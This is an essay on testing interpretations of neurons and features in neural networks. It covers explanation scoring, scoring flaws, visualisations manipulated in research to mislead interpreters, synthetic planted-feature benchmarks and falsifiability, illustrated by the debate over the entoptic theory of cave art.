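An early experiment tested readings of neurons by changing the source of the passages. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. For neuron 221, the sentences from any one source would have led to a confident label. In questions from the website Quora, the neuron responded most strongly to people asking what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears meant. In Wikipedia sentences, it responded most strongly to events introduced by a date, such as an air battle in September 1940. In novels, it responded most strongly to sentences about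 somebody taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

The full study used 624,712 sentences from four collections. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained the strongest activators or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but in only 14% of the random draws, so the patterns were mostly real similarities between the sentences. However, they didn't carry over from one collection to another, and the average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four. Directions that the researchers had picked at random did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets.

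BERT places related sentences near one another, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the model's space. The sentences farthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together and have something in common. Similarly, if someone lists the ten most north-easterly towns in each of four countries, the towns on each list will be close together and may well share a dialect, but "north-east" does not mean any of those dialects.

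One annotator also found 0.56 patterns per direction while another found 1.6, which suggests that some patterns depended more on the annotator than on the sentences. Unusual sentences were overrepresented too. The most isolated 1% of the Quora sentences supplied 48% of that collection's top activations, although the illusion persisted when the researchers removed those sentences.

Some directions were more consistently related to the text. The researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed this pattern, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of the pairs showed it in all four collections, which is still far more than expected by chance.

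The study by Bolukbasi and colleagues is now old, and it examined single neurons in a small model, not the dictionary features that researchers mostly label today. They also had no known correct readings to check against, so they compared readings with one another. This can show that a reading is incomplete, but not which reading is correct. Their advice to test every interpretation on several datasets is easy to follow, and researchers have little excuse for ignoring it.

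### Marking written explanations

If a label claims only that a neuron activates on certain inputs, researchers can check it directly by writing new inputs that fit the label and seeing whether the neuron activates. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this for 300 of the explanations that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's researchers had scored each explanation by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the text and correlating the predictions with the real values. Huang and colleagues drew their sample from the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8.

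Researchers tested the neuron explanations that had scored highest under OpenAI's method. For each explanation, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The neurons responded to 64% of these. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron, and only 50% of that text fitted the explanation. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday in the published example, and also responded to something in a sentence about Philadelphia. The harmonic mean of the two rates averaged 0.56. Randomly chosen neurons scored zero, so the explanations were far from worthless. But within this top-scoring group, explanations with higher OpenAI scores did not perform better on the new test (the correlation was -0.1).

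Huang and colleagues show with a made-up case how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. A neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The original scoring used five passages with the strongest activations and five random ones. The label's mistake shows up only if a random passage contains "2001". If a fraction $p$ of passages do, the chance of catching it is

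$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one passage in a thousand is like this, the test would miss the mistake about 99.5% of the time. A test that deliberately includes "2001" catches it immediately.

The researchers also tested whether the model used the neurons to process the concepts in their labels. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, setting them to the values they have when the year is 2000 should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations changed the output about as often as randomly chosen ones. Neurons with labels about numbers did better than random, but still much worse than neurons chosen because their measured activity tracked the relevant words. In the first layer, the 20% that tracked the words best accounted for about 80% of the effect, so the explanations were a poor way to find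 information that the neurons did carry.

Part of the problem is that English is vague. One explanation is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. More than 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous cases from their test sentences, but labels this vague are still hard to prove wrong.

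Researchers have since changed both the units they explain and the tests they use. In one newer test, known as fuzzing, a language model reads an explanation and some passages with certain words marked, then judges whether the marked words fit the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the way software prepared the passages could reveal the answers. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stored its activating examples as windows of 17 tokens, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. The marks therefore nearly always included the middle token when the right answer was yes, and almost never did when it was no.

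Chen tried a rule that answered yes whenever the middle token had a mark, regardless of the explanation or the text. On 1,001 stored runs covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small, its balanced accuracy was 0.979, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models that had read the explanations scored 0.838. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks on the negative examples had fallen at random positions, the rule would have scored 0.880 and would no longer have been clearly ahead of the language models. A rule that only counted the marks, and so did not depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

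OpenAI's older data had a similar flaw. Each neuron's file began with the passages that activated it most strongly, and a rule that predicted activity in the first five passages achieved a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions.

These results don't prove that the language models relied on the mark's position. In the few stored items where it pointed to the wrong answer, 16 for each model, they rarely chose that answer. Chen also cut ordinary text at random places, so that position gave no clue, and had a commercial model, Jev, predict the activations. Its predictions correlated with the real values at 0.331 when it had the right explanations and at 0.013 when it had shuffled ones. So explanations carry information about features, but a high score on the stored data was weak evidence of this, because a rule that used only the mark's position could score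 higher.

### Pictures that mislead

Researchers often infer what a unit in an image-processing network detects from a feature visualisation, a synthetic picture that a computer adjusts step by step until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. A picture that looks like feathers, for example, suggests that the unit detects feathers. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which they knew this kind of inference was wrong.

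The researchers' method works because synthetic pictures look nothing like photographs. They added a small classifier that distinguished the two with 99.49% accuracy, and connected it to a new unit. When the input was a photograph, the new unit copied an existing unit that responded to feathers. When the input was a visualisation in progress, it copied one that responded to doughnuts. Anyone who visualised the unit would see a doughnut, although with photographs it responded only to feathers. The researchers did this to the whole last layer of an image classifier, and could also make the visualisations of its units show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy at naming objects fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, a different trick made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

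Nobody expects such a deception to arise by accident, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an ordinary network. They used its last layer, where the answers are known because training assigns each unit a class, such as cats. If a visualisation of the cat unit shows what the network detects in cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for cat photographs were about as similar to those for the cat visualisation as to those for photographs of other things. The similarity to the visualisation rose only in the last third.

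The picture may still show the right thing, since a drawing of a cat can be recognisable without matching a photograph in every detail. The researchers accept that low-level differences would be harmless, but they object that the mismatch extended into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects.

Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, which can be illustrated with a unit that has only one input. Suppose the unit's activation $f(x)$ is lowest at $x=0$, where it is 0, and highest at $x=1$, where it is 1. Perfect visualisations would reveal both points, but $f(0.5)$ could still be anything from 0 to 1. The safest guess is 0.5, which can be off by as much as 0.5. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two extreme points can guarantee a smaller error. The guarantee improves only with strong extra knowledge, such as knowing that $f$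 is a straight line in a single variable.

This result describes the worst case, and visualisations of real units may be much more reliable. It also has some force for labels based only on the strongest activations, since they too rely on the top of the range. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

### Planted answers

The most direct way to know the right answer in advance is to train a network to carry out a computation you have chosen. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) did this with small networks similar to language models, and trained them so that parts outside the chosen computation could not affect the output. Another researcher can then test a method for finding the important parts by comparing the parts it identifies with the ones known to matter.

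Most recent work on sparse autoencoders plants directions instead of computations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and produced artificial activations by adding a few of them together:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i c_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is a planted direction, $b_i$ is 1 when that feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. The researchers then trained four well-regarded kinds of sparse autoencoder on the results. They gave each one a dictionary of exactly the right size and set it to use the right number of features, which nobody could do for a real model.

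In the easier version, every feature was equally common. Three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations, normally a fairly good result, but found almost none of the planted directions. One of them had close matches in its dictionary for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions, which shows that the task was possible. TopK uses a fixed number of features for every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

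In the harder version, some features were much more common than others, as seems to happen in real models. All four kinds of autoencoder now accounted for about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones. The autoencoders unsurprisingly missed the rarest features, which appeared about three times in a million samples. But the main finding, that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations quite well with a mostly wrong dictionary, doesn't depend on those features.

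In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test meant to be more realistic. It has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a broader one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They recommend dictionaries of only 4,096 entries because dictionaries for real models are probably also too small. Even a perfect score would therefore leave most of the features unfound, and no autoencoder they tried achieved one. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered features best but were poor at reconstruction. Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstructed well by exploiting accidental overlaps between the planted directions, without learning the directions themselves.

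The results also depend heavily on the settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic experiment in which TopK recovered 98.4% of 128 planted features when it could use 20 at a time and 23.4% when it could use 50. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best number of active features depended on whether researchers scored the dictionary's directions or the occasions when its entries were active.

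### From planted answers to large models

Nobody knows the correct features for a large language model, so tests with planted features matter only if their results carry over to real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that failures should carry over. Every activation in their artificial data is a sum of a few directions, as sparse autoencoders assume. A method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real model, where the assumption may be false. They add that their benchmark reproduces several patterns already seen in language models, including the tendency of Matryoshka autoencoders to do well on other benchmarks despite poor reconstruction.

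That is a reasonable argument, but it is not airtight. The planted directions are random, whereas training may arrange a real model's directions in ways that make some of them easier to find. A failure on artificial data is therefore strong grounds for suspicion and not quite a proof of failure elsewhere. Some negative conclusions carry over more safely because they concern an inference and not a method's success rate. Korznikov and colleagues found good reconstruction together with the wrong features, so nobody should treat good reconstruction as sufficient evidence of the right features in any model. (They found something similar with real activations, where autoencoders with partly random components scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.)

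Good results carry over to real models much less well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* says such comparisons "establish recovery for the chosen generator", meaning the procedure that produced the artificial data. If a real model stores some of its information in curved shapes or in groups of directions that only make sense together, a method's success at finding separate straight directions is little evidence that it will work on that model. TopK also did best when it had the right number of active features, which the person running the test knows but a researcher with a real model has to guess.

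Finding a direction also does not show that a model uses it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) treats these as separate claims that only an intervention can distinguish. It describes its figures, which come from a small synthetic model, as a calibration point for the easy case.

These tests also don't check the labels that people read. A planted direction in Korznikov's data is a list of 100 random numbers. It doesn't mean "legal language" or anything else, so nobody can misread it. These experiments test whether a method finds the right units, while Huang and colleagues tested whether descriptions of given units were accurate. A label on a dictionary feature in a large model depends on both steps, and one can fail even when the other succeeds.

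Archaeologists have the same difficulty generalizing from Beswick Creek Cave. Macintosh's error rate is useful evidence of how badly a confident outsider can do, but it comes from one Australian site with living testimony, and nobody knows what the rate would be for the bison of Altamira. Interpretability researchers can at least build test cases closer to the one they care about. They can also use planted features to test the scores themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) takes scores that researchers already use on language models, calculates them for autoencoders trained on planted features, and checks whether the autoencoders with better scores recovered more of those features. This works only for scores that can be calculated on artificial data, which excludes any that depend on reading text, because the planted features have no text to read.

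## Readings that nothing could contradict

Macintosh's identifications at Beswick Creek Cave could be shown to be wrong because he named particular species, and people who knew the site named different ones. An interpretation that fits almost any picture is much harder to correct, and finding that it fits tells us very little. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific statement must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. Rock art researchers have disagreed since 1988 about whether a famous theory of Ice Age signs meets that standard. Feature labels can fall short of it for similar reasons, though researchers can measure by how much.

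### The entoptic model

Lewis-Williams and Dowson wanted to explain the geometric signs in Upper Palaeolithic art, from the later part of the European Ice Age, without borrowing a meaning from any one living people. They started from laboratory research on altered states of consciousness. In the 1920s Heinrich Klüver began to analyse what people reported seeing in these states, and found that certain shapes kept recurring. Horowitz, who did not know of Klüver's work, later found much the same shapes. These patterns come from the visual system, which has probably changed little since the Ice Age, so Lewis-Williams and Dowson argued that people could see them then too.

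Their model begins with six common entoptic forms:

- grids, including lattices and hexagonal patterns;
- sets of parallel lines;
- dots and short flecks;
- zigzags, either angular or undulating;
- nested catenary curves (a catenary is the curve of a hanging chain), sometimes with a flickering zigzag along the outer edge;
- filigrees, or thin meandering lines.

Seven principles describe what can happen to these forms as someone perceives them. In replication, a form appears as it is. Fragmentation breaks it into pieces, so that a grid may become a ladder. Integration blends it with another image, superpositioning lays it over another image, and juxtapositioning sets it beside another image. Reduplication repeats it in a series, and rotation turns it in the field of vision.

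The model also divides the experience into three stages. In Stage 1, people see only geometric patterns. In Stage 2, they try to make sense of the patterns, so a hungry person might see a round shape as an orange, while a frightened person might see the same shape as a bomb. In Stage 3, often after a sensation of moving through a whirling tunnel, they see animals, people and monsters, and may feel that they have become part of the scene. The stages are "cumulative rather than sequential", because some people skip one and geometric patterns can persist to the end. Most of the evidence for the stages came from experiments with mescaline and LSD.

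Lewis-Williams and Dowson first tried the model on two bodies of rock art that they took to be the work of shamans. One was the art of the San of southern Africa, whose trance dances are well documented in nineteenth- and twentieth-century records. The other was the art of the Coso Range in California, where the link with shamans was more disputed. They found all six forms in both, and then in the Upper Palaeolithic art of Europe, on cave walls and on portable objects. They concluded that at least some of the European art originated in altered states.

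### How much the model can match

The six forms alone would be fairly restrictive, since a drawing of a bison matches none of them, but the principles and stages allow much more. Lewis-Williams and Dowson traced one form, the nested curves, through all of them. A set of nested curves counts as a replication. A zigzag counts too, because the zigzag along the curves' outer edge can appear without them, and fragmentation can break it into separate chevrons. In Stage 2 the curves can become an object. Some San paintings show them with bees, apparently as honeycombs, and in Coso art the boat-shaped outline that goes with them has a bighorn sheep's head, legs and tail. For Europe, they suggested more tentatively that the curves became the horns of an ibex at Niaux and the tusks of the mammoths at Rouffignac. In Stage 3 a zigzag may lie across an animal or a person.

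Some of these readings are persuasive on their own. Bees were a potent symbol of the power that San shamans used to enter trance, so evidence from outside the pictures supports the honeycomb reading. But a model that links one curve to a row of chevrons, a sheep and a mammoth will fit a great many images. The categories also overlap. Lewis-Williams and Dowson admitted that it is hard to tell whether a painted zigzag comes from the edge of the nested curves or from the separate zigzag form.

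Whitney Davis centred his objection on this in a comment published with the article. He wrote that "we have no good idea of what could not count as entoptic". If a sign looked unlike any of the six forms, a defender could always suggest that Palaeolithic people had seen it in trance. Davis thought this made the theory impossible to evaluate or refute.

Mario Consens complained that the model used only six of the more than 30 phosphenes, a class of entoptic patterns, that researchers had identified. He compared the result to a kaleidoscope, in which a few pieces and some rules of combination produce endless pictures. Lewis-Williams and Dowson had explained that they chose six of the most common types and left the spiral for separate treatment. A short list excludes more than a long one, so its length is not a fault in itself. The list becomes a fault if somebody chooses it with the art already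 in mind, or if the other patterns are kept in reserve for signs that match none of the six.

Paul Bahn raised a simpler difficulty. There are very few basic shapes that anyone can draw, so any large collection of non-figurative art will contain most of them. Some invented numbers show how strong this effect is. Suppose people who never entered trance drew various simple motifs, and each of the six forms made up 5% of them. A group of 20 motifs would contain all six forms only about 5% of the time, but a group of 100 would contain them about 96% of the time. Upper Palaeolithic art includes far more than 100 motifs, so the presence of all six is weak evidence unless their proportions are unusual too. The psychologist Colin Martindale pointed out that five of the six appear in a catalogue of the 20 basic scribbles of children aged two to four, and that the grid is a common combination of scribbles.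 (John Clegg, for his part, asked for a control.)

### The authors' replies

Lewis-Williams and Dowson had anticipated part of this. They wrote in their article that a single zigzag would not be persuasive evidence, and repeated in their reply to the comments that they did not treat every squiggle as entoptic. Their case depended on the six forms together with the transformations and the combinations with animals and people. They argued that children's scribbling could not explain why geometric signs appeared alongside such realistic animals for so long.

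This is a fair answer to the charge that Lewis-Williams and Dowson read trance into isolated marks, because a whole pattern is much harder to match by accident than a zigzag. But the European evidence is thinnest for the distinctive parts of the pattern. They conceded that Upper Palaeolithic examples of Stage 2 were harder to identify, and they expected further research to find examples as convincing as the San and Coso ones.

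They also pointed out that the model excludes certain spear-like signs, claviforms (club-shaped signs) and tectiforms (roof-shaped signs). They called these omissions a strength, because a theory that could explain any mark would have explained these. But they immediately suggested that tectiforms drawn in dots or enclosing grids might be connected with entoptic forms, which makes the exclusion look provisional. In the reply they added that the complete model excludes drawings by chimpanzees. They did not work through the comparison, and chimpanzee drawings are easy to exclude for a theory that relies partly on combinations with recognisable animals.

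In their reply, Lewis-Williams and Dowson accepted that a disconfirmation would need some feature $x$ whose presence would show that the art did not come from altered states. They could not name one with confidence. Some writers had proposed scenes of fights and hunts as an $x$ for southern African art, until further work suggested that people also experience fights and hunts in trance. Any future $x$ might prove to occur in trance too. Lewis-Williams and Dowson added that observations depend on theories and can be mistaken, so no observation could refute a hypothesis conclusively. In their view, researchers should therefore prefer the hypothesis with the best overall fit, judged by the amount and variety of data it explains, its testability, its power to predict and suggest new research, and its agreement with established findings.

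They were right that a single awkward observation seldom settles a scientific question. But judging theories by fit favors permissive ones, because a theory that allows more kinds of picture will explain more of them. They also listed testability, but they had just explained why they could not supply a decisive test. The philosopher Alison Wylie, who was much more sympathetic than Davis, still asked what would disconfirm the model. She argued that it is the best explanation only to the extent that researchers can show that trance is uniquely associated with such images.

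Luke (2010), in *Rock art or Rorschach*, suggested that philosophical biases lead theorists of the entoptic model to see what they want to see, as people do in an inkblot test. He proposed instead that the recurring shapes may not originate in the eye and visual cortex.

### What a label rules out

A feature label is falsifiable to the extent that it predicts which inputs will leave the feature inactive. "Russian text" predicts inactivity on English novels, French recipes and computer code, so a strong response to any of them would count against it. "Written language" rules out much less, and no activation could contradict a label such as "various kinds of content".

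A broad label can also fail when it fits an input but the feature stays inactive. People often excuse these failures. Bahn asked why figures that are half human and half animal are rare in European caves if people commonly hallucinate them. Lewis-Williams and Dowson replied that such figures are rare in San art too, where one survey area had 88 of them, compared with 6,321 human and 3,942 animal figures. They added that societies choose which visions to depict. The reply is sensible, but it means the absence of an expected image no longer counts against the theory. Similarly, a feature's inactivity on a legal text no longer counts against the label "legal language" if its defender takes the label to mean "some legal language, in some circumstances".

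Recall and precision measure the two kinds of failure. Recall is the share of the feature's activations that the label covers. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature.

Suppose a feature responds only to job titles, which make up 1% of the tokens in a collection of text. Someone labels it "words related to people", which is true of 20% of the tokens. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, the feature is active on 100 and the label fits 2,000, including all of those 100:

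$$\text{recall} = \frac{100}{100} = 100\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{100}{2{,}000} = 5\%$$

The label fits every activation, but the feature activates on only 5% of the inputs that fit the label. Anyone who looked only at the feature's activations would find no errors.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) made a similar point by simulating an ideal neuron that matched a concept exactly and then damaging the concept's labels. Wrongly adding the label to extra inputs cut precision by about half and left recall unchanged, while removing half of the correct labels did the reverse. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, was a poor measure for rare features. For a neuron active on 1% of inputs, removing half of the correct labels lowered accuracy by only 0.005. Similarly, a label for the job-title feature that never predicted any activation would be 99% accurate, because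 the feature is nearly always inactive.

The same distinction applies to the dispute over the cave signs. Lewis-Williams and Dowson showed that their model covers most of the signs, which resembles high recall. Wylie was asking how often art with these forms comes from trance, which is closer to precision.

### How automated scoring tests a label

Automated scoring is an attempt to test feature labels in a way that could show they are wrong. The researcher mixes unseen examples that activate the feature with examples that don't, and a language model uses the label to predict which are which.

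The common methods give the scoring model different tasks. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the feature activates at every token. In detection, it judges only whether a whole passage activates the feature, which takes less computation. In fuzzing, it judges particular tokens. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tested detection with the ten passages that activated a feature most strongly and ten random passages. Its detection score was roughly the chance that the scoring model would rank an activating passage above a random one, so guessing would score 0.5.

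Scoring methods can disagree about the same label. Paulo and colleagues describe a label that scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Across 800 interpretations, the rank correlation between detection and simulation scores was 0.44. They suggest using the disagreements to find out what is wrong with a label, which seems more useful than averaging the scores.

Balanced tests have a less obvious weakness, because they contain a far higher proportion of positive examples than ordinary text does. Suppose we test the label "words related to people" for the job-title feature on ten active and ten inactive tokens. The label fits all ten active tokens and, on average, about two of the inactive ones. Its precision on the test is therefore about 84%, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on active and inactive tokens) is about 90%. In ordinary text its precision is still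 5%. These figures are all correct, but a reader who sees only "90%" will probably think the label is much better than it is.

A label can also score well by identifying roughly where a feature is active, even if it doesn't identify what the feature responds to. Chen examined OpenAI's older simulation data with a predictor that used the average activation of each passage and no information about individual words. Its correlation with the real activations was 0.288, well above that of GPT-4's published predictions. No label contains those averages, so the predictor isn't a practical alternative, but its result shows that a label could get a respectable score by identifying only the right sort of passage. Chen recommends reporting every score beside the best score a rule can achieve without using the label.

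Blind scoring helps with vague labels, which differ from broad ones. "Words related to people" is broad, but most readers would roughly agree on what it covers. "Emotionally significant phrasing" is vague because it leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it. Someone who already knows that the feature responded to a passage can nearly always find something emotionally significant in it. A scoring model that isn't told which passages the feature responded to can't stretch the label for those passages alone. The score then measures the label as that model applied it, and a person may apply it differently.

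### Negatives that are hard to tell apart

Random negative examples are usually too easy to expose the mistake in Huang and colleagues' made-up label, "the years 2000 and 2001". The test needs hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble the positive examples but do not activate the feature.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, observed that automatically written explanations tend to be too broad. They chose similar sentences as negatives and found that these falsified explanations more effectively. If the ten negative tokens for the job-title feature were all words such as "cousin" and "neighbour", the label "job titles" would still be right every time, but "words related to people" would wrongly fit all ten, and its balanced accuracy would drop from about 90% to 50%, the same as guessing.

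Hard negatives are selected to be difficult, so scores on them don't measure error rates on ordinary text. The selection also depends on how similarity is measured. For instance, testing on sentences with similar vocabulary may not reveal a confusion that depends on tone. It makes sense to report results on both hard and random negatives.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) searched for two kinds of counterexample. For each feature that supposedly detected reasoning, a language model wrote text that contained no reasoning but might still activate the feature. The model also paraphrased reasoning passages that had activated the feature strongly, keeping their content but changing their vocabulary and syntax. If a feature responds to the first kind of text, or stops responding after a paraphrase, it probably detects wording that often accompanies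 reasoning. This test is much more demanding than checking whether the label fits more typical passages.

### One label for many features

A label may describe a feature correctly without distinguishing it from other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled in two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and about 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, which McCann calls descriptive collision. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features across 18 layers.

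Picking one feature out of 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information, and a label supplied only 6.65 on average. That leaves a reader with 2.85 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. The experts knew that their labels left out qualifications, which they recorded in separate notes. They noted that various "plural nouns" features were active in algebra, in scientific and coding contexts, or in several languages, and in one note they wrote "not sure if spurious".

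Ordinary scoring examines one feature at a time, so it does not test whether the label would fit another feature just as well. McCann proves that two features with the same label and identical patterns of activity must get the same detection score. This is not very worrying, because no description of the inputs could separate two such features. A shared label matters more when the features respond to different texts. Then the label cannot be completely accurate for all of them, and a test with enough close negatives should reveal some of the error.

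McCann's proposed remedy, discrimination scoring, supplies negatives of this kind systematically. For each feature, the researcher finds the other features whose activity overlaps with it most. A language model then reads the label and compares a text that activates only the target feature with a text that activates only one of these neighbours. A label that fits both texts equally well will score about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the method takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. McCann also suggests a simpler alternative, dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This seems too crude, since it would divide the score of every "plural nouns" feature by 101 even where the label was accurate.

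The headline figures need some care. Many of the common labels concern grammatical number, such as "plural animate nouns" and "promotes singular verbs", so the collection is not a representative sample of what a model contains. It also combines two models and many layers. Readers are unlikely to confuse a feature in Pythia with one in Gemma, and representing plural nouns at several stages of processing may be useful. McCann acknowledges that some collisions may be harmless, and expects labels written by language models to collide even more often, but has not measured this. Still, a statement such as "the model uses its plural-noun feature here" is incomplete if dozens of features fit that label.

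### Rescuing a label from a counterexample

If the feature labelled "Russian text" responds strongly to a Bulgarian passage, someone who favours that label can defend the interpretation in several ways. The response might be noise, or the passage might contain Russian names. The feature might be for Russian and have responded in error. Or the label might need changing, perhaps to "Cyrillic text" or to "Russian and sometimes other Slavic text". If the feature then stays inactive on a Russian recipe, the defender can say that a narrower feature for recipes is responding instead.

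Any of these moves could be correct. If researchers had to abandon a label after one counterexample, they would lose many good labels along with the bad ones. A move is legitimate if it leads to a new prediction that could fail, and someone tests that prediction on inputs that weren't used to defend the label.

The revised label "Cyrillic text" can be tested because it predicts that the feature will respond to Ukrainian and stay inactive on Russian written in Latin letters. "Russian and sometimes other Slavic text" fits the Bulgarian passage but makes no definite prediction about the next one. Researchers can check the explanation involving Russian names by removing the names. The claim that a recipe feature took over is reasonable if somebody finds that feature and shows that it is active on the recipes where the Russian feature is not. Without that evidence, the same claim could be made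 about any missing activation. Dismissing the response as noise requires a cutoff chosen before anyone saw the awkward case.

Lewis-Williams and Dowson used evidence from outside the disputed pictures to argue that the painted fights and hunts came from trance. They cited research indicating that such events are part of trance experience. This is a reasonable defense, but once a theory of trance can accommodate everyday scenes as well as fantastic ones, finding either kind supports it less than before. Defenders of a theory are usually quicker to offer such a defense than to lower their confidence accordingly.

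Automated revision of labels raises the same issue. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, the language model that wrote the counterexamples also produced a final interpretation of each feature from all the evidence. The procedure runs for several rounds, so later counterexamples can test earlier interpretations. But the final interpretation is based on every result so far, so its agreement with those results doesn't test it. Testing it requires new text, preferably chosen by someone who wants to disprove it.

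### From weak hypotheses to strong ones

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that much of the field relied on intuition and attractive pictures when it needed hypotheses that could fail. They wrote that inspecting visualisations, like a Rorschach test, can reinforce the researcher's biases, and warned that "an unquantifiable hypothesis risks being an unfalsifiable hypothesis". To show how a claim can improve, they worked through four versions of a hypothesis about feature-selective neurons, which respond much more to one kind of thing than to others.

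The very weak version of the claim that selective neurons are important is that they are the foundation of how a network functions. Nobody can test this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. The weak version predicts that if selectivity is important, researchers should find selective neurons. They might find none, but finding some would prove little, because the neurons might exist by chance or have no effect. The average version predicts that removing selective neurons will make the network less accurate.

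The strong version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that removing more selective neurons will do more damage. It also includes the competing hypothesis that the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, in which case removing those directions should do more damage. Whatever the result, the experiment should make at least one of the two accounts less plausible.

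Leavitt and Morcos had good reason to distrust the weak version. In earlier work, they had trained image classifiers with a penalty that discouraged neurons from responding selectively to particular classes. That selectivity was largely unnecessary, and reducing it sometimes improved the networks' performance. Someone looking inside an ordinary network would have found many selective neurons and might have concluded they were essential.

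Their scale also applies to feature labels. "This feature captures something about Russian" is very weak. "This feature responds to some Russian passages" can fail but is hardly worth testing. "This feature responds to Russian and not to Bulgarian" is much better, and it improves again if the researcher adds that the rival label "Cyrillic text" would predict a response to both. Even a strong hypothesis can sometimes be defended after it fails a test. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a network may have redundant pathways, so that removing a feature it really uses makes no difference. That explanation is legitimate when someone locates the other pathway, but otherwise researchers can use it to defend any claim about what a network uses.

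In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos urged researchers to study activity spread across neurons, and the directions found by sparse autoencoders are now a standard unit of study. Automated scoring has also made it routine to attach numbers to labels. This only partly answers their complaint about quantification, because a score can be precise and still barely drop when a label is far too broad. Standards of evidence have also risen. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a description as moderately supported if it predicts activations on unseen positive and negative examples. For stronger support, it must also hold up on hard negatives and distinguish the feature from similar ones.

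Researchers have begun to borrow more formal methods from statistics. If someone tests 131,000 features at the usual 5% level and none of them has any effect, about 6,500 will appear to have one by chance. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera compares a model's behaviour with and without each feature and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features that pass. Researchers using the method can also stop collecting data at any time without increasing the rate of false positives, which guards against the common practice of collecting data until a result looks significant. But the method tests only whether a feature is causally necessary, so a feature with the wrong label can still pass.

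## Arguing from resemblance to something known

Researchers often choose a label by comparing a feature with something they already understand. If a direction in a language model responds to stories about eviction and unpaid debts, they may call it "desperation", because people in such stories are usually desperate. Archaeologists make a similar move when they interpret ancient paintings with the help of people whose customs they can observe. Both are arguing by analogy, and the argument has a simple form:

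1. The source (the familiar case) has properties A, B and C, and also D.
2. The target (the unfamiliar case) has A, B and C.
3. So the target probably has D as well.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. A tuna has fins, a tail and a streamlined body, and it breathes through gills. A dolphin also has fins, a tail and a streamlined body, but it breathes with lungs. Both animals have this shape because it helps them swim fast, which has no bearing on how they breathe.

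### Counting likenesses and tracing causes

Archaeologists have good historical reasons to distrust analogy. In *The Reaction against Analogy*, Wylie (1985) gives the example of W. J. Sollas, who matched Ice Age cultures with living peoples in lectures first delivered in 1906. He linked one culture to the San of southern Africa and a later one to the Inuit. He believed that these living peoples were descended from the Ice Age ones and that stronger races had driven them to the edges of the world, and he concluded that "justice belongs to the strong". Wylie points out that Sollas had assumed the similarities his comparisons were supposed to establish.

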